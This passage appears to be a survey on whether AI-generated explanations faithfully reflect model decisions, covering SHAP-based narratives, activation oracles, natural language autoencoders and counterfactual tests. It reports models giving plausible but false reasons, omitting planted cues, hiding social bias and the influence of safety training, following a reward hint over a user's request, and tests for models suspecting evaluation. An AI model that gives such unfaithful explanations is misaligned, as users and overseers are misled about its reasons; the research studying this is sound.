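| Age | 2nd, raises score, 40–50 | 1st, raises score, 50–60 | Rank, value |

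One swap in the order counts as two rank errors, but vague wording is not penalized. If a narrative mentions "several" past failures without giving a number, He and Martens count the value as correct, while Van den Bulck and colleagues leave it out of the calculation. The check covers only these three properties, so the false sentence about a score of 0.45 would pass, as would any invented medical mechanism.

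He and Martens trained decision-tree models on five datasets, covering exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. A DeepSeek model then wrote 100 narratives, each about the four highest-scoring features of one case. The researchers repeated this four times and kept the worst set, in which 31 narratives contained at least one error. Most errors were in how the features were ranked. Some narratives also gave the effect that common sense would suggest instead of the surprising one in the scores. For one student, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the DeepSeek model wrote that it had lowered it.

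The researchers then returned the errors to a narrator for revision. In the simplest design, the feedback named only the feature and the type of error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, this reduced the unfaithful narratives from 30 to 3. The starting number was 30 this time because the extraction step does not always give the same result. Adding a critic that spelled out each correction left 9 unfaithful narratives. One of these listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The critic had told the narrator to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so the misleading phrase stayed. Some of the remaining errors were mistakes by the extractor, so the critic's disadvantage with Claude was smaller than the difference between 3 and 9. The other four language models did better with a critic.

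Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text undid most of the gains, leaving 25 or 28 unfaithful narratives, depending on the type of critic. This agent sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense or grouping similar features, which changed their order.

These counts depend on how well the extractor finds claims. In Kamalov's study, a rule-based checker found 120 claims about direction or ranking in a sample of reports where a language-model judge found 8,615 claims about direction. Measured against two other language-model judges, the checker caught only 2% to 6% of the reports with direction errors. Kamalov therefore used the stronger judge to measure accuracy. When the narrators had to fill in a fixed form, a model with 3 billion parameters stated the direction correctly in 74% of its claims, one with 14 billion in 92%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Across all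 prompts, Claude made 2 errors in 4,228 claims.

So a strong current model makes almost no mistakes when it copies directions from a table, but it did far worse on claims that the table could not support. To check statements about whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction, Kamalov restored the hidden data and ran the prediction model again. With an unconstrained prompt, only 17% of Claude's statements were correct. Some reports gave a PET scan's small contribution as a reason it was unlikely to matter, which is the same kind of mistake as the subtraction in the heart example. Claude's accuracy rose to 82% with the fixed form, and to 99.9% when software tested each claim against the prediction model and sent the false ones back.

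### Errors that differ between social groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the narratives are equally faithful for everyone. From each of their datasets, which covered loans, promotions, school results and law school admissions, they selected 100 people whom a prediction model had classified unfavourably. Five language models then explained each decision from its three highest SHAP scores. The language models' accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was as follows:

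| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the promotion data, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

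The error does not depend on gender, but it affects women more often than men. In the sample, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. A woman who contests the decision after receiving a wrong explanation would be arguing against a reason the model did not use.

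To find the source of such gaps, the researchers generated narratives from prompts that disclosed attributes such as sex, age and race, withheld them, or swapped one for a different value. The prediction models had never used these attributes. Relabelling young employees as older barely changed how often GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right (34% before, 32% after), so the errors came from the other facts in the profile.

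The attributes themselves did affect what the narratives covered. When the prompt disclosed race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives for non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of those for white applicants, included a disclaimer that characteristics such as race had played no role. The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words. When the prompt included race, the narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when it did not.

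Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the attributes were withheld. The samples were small enough that the tests could have missed modest differences.

### A clinical system

NEURON, designed for hospital use by Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), is an example of such a pipeline. It predicts whether a patient in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The researchers tested it on stored records from a Boston hospital, not on patients under treatment.

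The system computes SHAP scores for each patient, and ordinary code lists the main features, their values and whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk. A language model then combines this list with the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a table of clinical thresholds. One resulting narrative attributes a patient's low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. The SHAP scores show only that low oxygen raised the predicted risk, though the medical explanation may be sound. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution, so a reader cannot easily tell which parts of the narrative describe the prediction and which are medical knowledge added by the language model.

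Some of the model's inputs can't be put into words. NEURON represents each patient's medical codes partly as a list of 32 numbers with no individual meaning. The researchers report that the narratives cover 94% of the attribution from the main features, but this figure excludes those 32 numbers.

They also compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP scores. The narratives scored 0.807 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.558 for the plain text. The researchers call these scores "human-aligned", but another language model assigned them. Nearly all of the gain was in plausibility, usefulness and help with making sense of the case. Faithfulness rose only from 0.753 to 0.761.

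### Using attributions to steer an explanation

In the systems so far, the scores are the content of the explanation. Attributions can also guide a model while it writes an explanation of its own. G-TEx, by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, does this in four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict only the label, for example whether one sentence implies another.
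2. Use that model's attention weights to find the most important words, or pairs of words or phrases, in each input.
3. Turn them into a graph, with each token as a node and links between the important ones.
4. Insert a layer that reads this graph into a second copy of the language model, and train that copy to write a label followed by an explanation.

The new layer updates the numbers that represent each token by mixing in the average of its neighbours in the graph. If "leans" and "touching" are linked, each one's representation carries information about the other, and the model can use both when it writes.

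To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives into the input and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention an inserted adjective that changed the label. The largest improvement was on ComVE, a dataset of statements that contradict common sense. With the language model BART, the share of all inputs with an unfaithful explanation fell from 70.5% to 58.3%, so the reported gain of "12.18%" is in percentage points.

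Most of that gain came from a more stable model rather than better explanations. Among the inputs where an inserted word changed the label, the share with an unfaithful explanation fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. The two sets of figures imply that inserted words changed the label for about 77% of inputs before and 66% after. The result on e-SNLI is more convincing because, with the language model T5, the unfaithful share among inputs whose label changed fell from 47.7% to 33.3%.

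The highlights also may not describe the model whose answer the text explains, because they come from the label-only model and the second copy produces that answer. The graph layer affects the label as well as the explanation, so G-TEx partly changes the model to fit the highlights.

CLUE, by Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, explains why a model is unsure of its answer. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities:

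u(X) = −Σᵢ P(yᵢ | X) · log P(yᵢ | X)

This is zero when one verdict has a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

CLUE then uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model connected, such as a date in the claim and a different date in the evidence. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three most important pairs go into the prompt, and the fact-checking model writes its verdict followed by an explanation of its uncertainty. An optional step makes the chosen phrases dominate in 100 of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) by multiplying the attention to all other words by 0.01.

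Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations tended to mention the inserted words that changed the model's uncertainty most. They report a correlation, where zero means that the explanations mention influential words no more than others. Ordinary prompting gave negative correlations for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. CLUE with attention steering raised them to between 0.02 and 0.10. For Qwen on the more realistic dataset, the correlation rose from −0.080 to 0.102. The improvement is consistent, but a correlation of 0.1 is still weak. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that the researchers supplied.

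Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims and put a CLUE explanation first about twice as often as one from ordinary prompting. They slightly preferred the version of CLUE without attention steering, although it had scored lower on faithfulness. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering makes the text read less naturally because it ties the text to phrases that are sometimes only fragments.

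## Reading explanations out of a model's activations

An attribution score relates parts of the input to the output but leaves out most of what the network computes in between. Researchers have also tried to explain these intermediate computations directly. They record the activation at one layer and position, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and give it to a second language model trained to describe such vectors in words. For the heart patient, they might record the activation at the last word before the answer. The description is post-hoc, but the original model computed the activation before it answered.

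A language model turns every token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer, so it can also take other vectors as input. Researchers write a prompt with a placeholder token and replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, or add the activation a few layers later. Models that haven't been trained for this task are poor at describing the activations, so the methods differ mainly in how they train a model to explain them.

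### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained an explainer model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Nobody can read the correct answers needed for training off the activations, so they used conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For example, the instruction might tell an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the explainer learns to answer questions about the assistant's tone. In some training examples, the explainer receives activations only from the conversation after the instruction.

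Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, named this kind of explainer an "activation oracle" and trained it on more varied data. They added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations were recorded. The full training set had about a million examples. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

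An oracle can also base its answer on the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently gave an unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. In the heart patient's case, an oracle could recover the words "flat ST segment" and reason about them as a doctor would, without using any trace of the model's decision.

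### Natural language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training also works only where researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, replaced the known answers with a round trip. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. Training repeats these steps:

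1. Run the model under study on some text, record an activation h at one layer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a modified copy of the model, which writes a description z in a few short passages.
3. Give z, but not h, to the reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from. It outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and give the verbalizer −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward.

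The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it needs reinforcement learning, as did Hendricks and colleagues' generator of sentences about birds. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

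FVE = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and doing no better than guessing h̄ gives 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE measures how closely the reconstructed vectors match the originals, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

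### Keeping the text readable

The reward doesn't require z to be readable, so the verbalizer could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. Starting from plain copies of the model also made training unstable, because the verbalizer had never received a mid-network activation as an embedding and so wrote nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's reply from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Supervised training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the verbalizer when its next-word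 probabilities drift from those it had after the supervised stage. They measure this drift with KL divergence, which Kim and colleagues used to keep two attention maps alike.

To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

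In the supervised stage, however, Claude never saw the activations and could only guess from the text what a model might be computing. The verbalizer learns its vocabulary from those guesses, much as the early system that Lipton described learned its wording from human players. The researchers acknowledge that training on these guesses introduces unknown biases.

### A planned rhyme and an ignored tool result

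Two of the paper's case studies each concern a single output. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor (AR). Then they added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

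h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result also depended on the layer. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An NLA describes only the layer it was trained on, so it can miss a reason that the model represents elsewhere.

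A vector made from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting vector. Odd numbers then became more common than with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to write one. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

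In the second case study, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that result. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

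They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features inside the network contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 492. In this case the NLA gave a correct reason that the model's answer left out.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the NLA paper, re-examined four of the published case studies, including these two. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The case studies still show that NLA-based explanations can be correct, but this finding makes them weaker evidence that reading the activation was necessary.

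In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the verbalizer reads the vector. They gave vectors that no text had produced to the NLAs Anthropic had released for four open models. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". The descriptions named the missing fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

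### Invented details

The verbalizer does not receive the text that produced an activation, and its descriptions contain many false claims about that text. For example, a description of the couplet quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the prompt.

To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 descriptions and compare them with the original texts. The texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details. Many of the false claims were close to correct. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

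The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at neighbouring positions, because true claims recurred more often than false ones. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

The released NLAs for open models make even more unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of these NLAs' claims. One text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When the researchers trained their own NLAs on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

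Yet the descriptions were informative. A language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support can also still be true of the activation. The couplet's first line doesn't mention a rabbit, so this kind of check would count a mention of the planned rhyme as an unsupported claim.

Agreement between explainers may be a weak check on their accuracy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an oracle's answer with an NLA's description of the same activation and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could still be right if each described a different part of what the activation contains.

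Lek and colleagues show that the reward can also ignore true information. Because all the vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach with a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero, so the lowest possible error is 2. A true description that rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, and the description has earned nothing for halving the possibilities.

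Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If a noisy arrow might point either up or right, a description that rules out up and down now helps, because the arrow must then point right. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions were about as useful to readers as before.

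### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Readers can check claims about the input text against that text. They have no such check for claims about what an activation does inside the model, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that NLA training does not test these claims either. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of an activation is faithful only if the role it describes is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.
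2. NLA training scores a description by how closely the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
3. To recover the activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to tell it apart from others.
4. A description can provide that information and still be wrong about the activation's role.

A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a description gets the role right.

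Their example describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. If mentioning those words identifies the activation well enough to reconstruct it, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score. Similarly, a description for the heart patient might list his age and his flat ST segment, and attribute the answer to the ST segment. It could score well even if his age had decided the answer.

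The first premise sets a demanding standard. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), for example, counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly does not consider whether it describes the model's later computation. But a person who asks why the model gave its answer wants to know about that computation.

One result seems to count against the argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests the reward favours truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, not about an activation's role. They add that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. This would be expected if the score depends on how close a claim is to the right topic and true claims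 are usually the closest.

Lek and colleagues cite an independent experiment that supports them. Researchers trained NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the descriptions Claude supplied for the supervised stage. In one run, every description ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

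In another run, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. The finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that had started normally, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. One likely reason for the similar scores is that Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about that word. Even in the normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims, so these percentages may not apply to large models. But the experiment shows that NLAs with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in accuracy.

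The editing experiments are the best evidence on the other side. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description changed the numbers the model chose, which should not have happened if "reward" had corresponded to nothing the model used. Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations influenced the output, but they object that the intervention showed this, not the reconstruction score, and that the activations' role remains uncertain. The activation might have encoded the instructions, a belief about the reward or a tendency towards even numbers, and the edit could have had the same effect in each case.

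The two sides agree that a reconstruction score proves little by itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support each case study with another method. They differ more on how widely the advice to read for themes and then check them applies. It works for a rhyme or a sum, but Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model privately suspects it is being tested, and no one can observe such a suspicion directly. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the check is unavailable in the cases where the tool is most needed.

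NLA descriptions seldom contain causal claims. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected prompt changes known to alter a model's behaviour, and looked for the connection in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. A description for the heart patient would probably mention his age, his ST segment and heart disease, but the reader would have to infer the causal link between them.

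Šekrst and Geld propose a test, based on the "mouse" experiment, for descriptions that do state a role. A researcher would edit only the claim about the role, then run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the output barely changes, the score is not evidence for the claim, and the researcher should mark the claim as unverified. If the output does change, the researcher can add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as it should if the claim is true.

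## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Researchers can also test an explanation without looking inside the model, by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose a researcher adds one word to the heart patient's profile, so that it describes "an anxious male patient", and the answer changes from "heart disease" to "no heart disease". Nothing else in the input changed, so the word influenced the answer. If the model's explanation of the new answer mentions the normal cholesterol and blood pressure but not the anxiety, it omits a factor known to have affected the answer.

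For each change to the input, researchers check whether it altered the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Faithful explanations should mention the changes that altered the answer and leave out the rest. Because random sampling can also alter the answer, researchers either have the model always choose its most probable answer or sample many answers with and without the change and compare how often each answer appears.

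### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, applied this idea to small language models that they had trained on human explanations from e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. They inserted words into the inputs in two ways. One method put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other used a second network trained to fill gaps in a text with words that suit a given label. Both methods tried four positions in each input, with four candidates per position. If an insertion changed the answer and the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, the researchers counted the explanation as unfaithful.

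In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When "blue" was added before "suit" in the second sentence, the model changed its answer to "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

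The researchers tested four ways of connecting the answer and the explanation, and only one of them produced post-hoc explanations. That version gave these results:

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, explanation omitted the insertion | Unfaithful share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| CoS-E | 56.8% | 85.6% | 48.6% |
| ComVE | 58.1% | 73.8% | 42.9% |

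The paper's highest shares are 37%, 59% and 52%, but they come from versions in which a separate model chose the answer after reading the explanation.

The last column doesn't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful in general, because a longer search would find more failures and an input counts as passed if no insertion changes its answer. The results also depend on which words are inserted. On e-SNLI, the post-hoc explanations omitted 55% of the influential random words but only 41% of the influential words from the trained network, perhaps because the random words were rarer.

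Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the model's explanations. For one pair of sentences, the model predicted "neutral", and its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted "entailment", so the stated reason did not lead to the original prediction. They could build such pairs for 45% of the e-SNLI inputs in the post-hoc version, and about one in six of those pairs produced a different prediction from the original.

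### Planted cues

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested influences that matter more in practice than a random adjective, including social bias and the tendency to agree with a user's suggestion. It found that models could follow these influences while giving other reasons for their answers. Later researchers have planted many kinds of cue, which are parts of a prompt that point to an answer without being a reason for it.

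Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reran this kind of test on three small open models, using multiple-choice questions and three cues. One cue was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another put the answer in a metadata tag, and the third used black squares to mark the correct option in several worked examples and the cued option in the question itself. The cue always pointed to an answer other than the model's original one. They kept only the questions where the model switched to the cued answer, and had another language model judge whether the model's text acknowledged the cue. For every combination of model, dataset and cue, at least 80% of the texts failed to acknowledge it. Almost no texts acknowledged the squares or the metadata.

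The texts in both studies are chains of thought, written before the answer, so these numbers don't measure post-hoc explanations. But the same design would work for post-hoc explanations. A researcher could add "A Stanford professor thinks this patient is healthy" to the heart patient's profile, wait for the model's answer, and then ask for the reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava don't accept that these omissions prove unfaithfulness, because any short text leaves out some influences and an omission may only mean that the text is incomplete. They reasoned that if brevity was the cause, some of many sampled texts should mention the cue. With the professor cue, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. With the squares and the metadata, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. The argument is therefore plausible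 for some cues and weak for others. It is also little help to a user who reads only one explanation, particularly when the omitted cue changed the answer.

### Explanations that mention everything

Both tests consider only changes that altered the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model that repeats its whole input as the explanation will therefore never fail, because it always mentions the inserted word, even though its explanations don't show which words mattered.

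To close the loophole, the researcher also has to count mentions of changes that made no difference. In this invented example, a researcher makes 100 changes:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not influential | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The inserted-word test uses only the top row and gives 8/20, or 40% unfaithful. The correlation between influence and mention uses all four cells:

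φ = (12 · 64 − 8 · 16) / √(20 · 80 · 28 · 72) ≈ 0.36

A value of 1 means that the explanations mention every influential change and no others. If they mentioned half of the changes in each row, the correlation would be 0. A model whose explanations mention every change also gets no credit, because mentions that never vary cannot correlate with influence.

This yes-or-no version is called Phi-CCT. The original Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, measures influence on a continuous scale, because a change that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not. CCT therefore uses the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the change (P) and after it (Q):

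TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum is over the possible answers y. CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. When Siegel and colleagues changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses" in a pair about whether the horses were scrawny, the distance was 0.7. The model's new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as a mention.

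The inserted-word test and CCT can give opposite rankings of explanations. Siegel and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model explain its answers on e-SNLI and on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with long human explanations. The ECQA explanations did better on the inserted-word test, with 24% unfaithful compared with 29% for e-SNLI. But they did worse on CCT, scoring only 0.08 against 0.41. They mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered, probably because they repeated large parts of the question. When the model explained before answering, CCT fell on both of these datasets and rose on ComVE, so neither order was consistently better.

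*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 75 models, introduced Phi-CCT, a test that doesn't need answer probabilities, which some companies don't disclose. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the inserted-word test accounted for 9%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) based a training reward on Phi-CCT.

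The 2025 study also found that both correlations depend on how rare influential changes are. Suppose the explanations in the invented example still mention 60% of influential changes and 20% of the others, but only 20 changes in 1,000 are influential. The correlation drops from 0.36 to 0.14, even though the explanations are no worse. Influential changes can be this rare in practice, as on ComVE, where only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answers of one large Qwen model. Rarity also makes the correlations favour short explanations, because most of the changes that long explanations mention won't have mattered.

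The researchers therefore proposed F-AUROC, which uses the two percentages directly. They ask for explanations at several levels of detail and plot the share of influential changes mentioned against the share of other changes mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The invented model's single point gives an area of 0.70 in both cases.

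Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher, but this doesn't show that they are better at observing their own decisions. The tasks tested common sense, and Siegel and colleagues note that a competent model may decide on the same grounds as a person. It could then score well by writing the explanation a person would write.

### Changing whole concepts

People are more likely to ask whether an applicant's gender affected a decision than whether a stray adjective did. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality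 but never gender.

To find such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages. It then rewrites the question with one concept removed or swapped between the people, keeping the rest the same. The model under study answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is the average shift in the answers:

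CE(x, C) = average over rewrites x′ of D_KL( P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

This is the KL divergence from earlier sections, here measured between two sets of answer probabilities. The researchers compare it with how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, again according to the second language model. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in that question.

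They applied the method to 30 questions from a social-bias task by Turpin and colleagues, in which the model must choose between two people on flimsy evidence. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say which of them is "generally incompetent".

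| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the concept that barely mattered and never the one that did. The correlation across its three pairs of numbers is −0.5. Three pairs are too few to rely on, so a statistical model pools information across all 30 questions, which moves the score to −0.34.

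Both models nearly always declined to choose, explaining that the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, which left the description just as ambiguous, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had evidently contributed to the refusals. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, and say that earlier work had not reported explanations that hide the influence of that training.

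Swapping the men's wealth exposed a social bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich as when he was poor, which runs against the usual stereotype. The explanations did not mention this bias either.

Across the 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). It could also mislead a buyer, because GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, despite its higher score. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety training.

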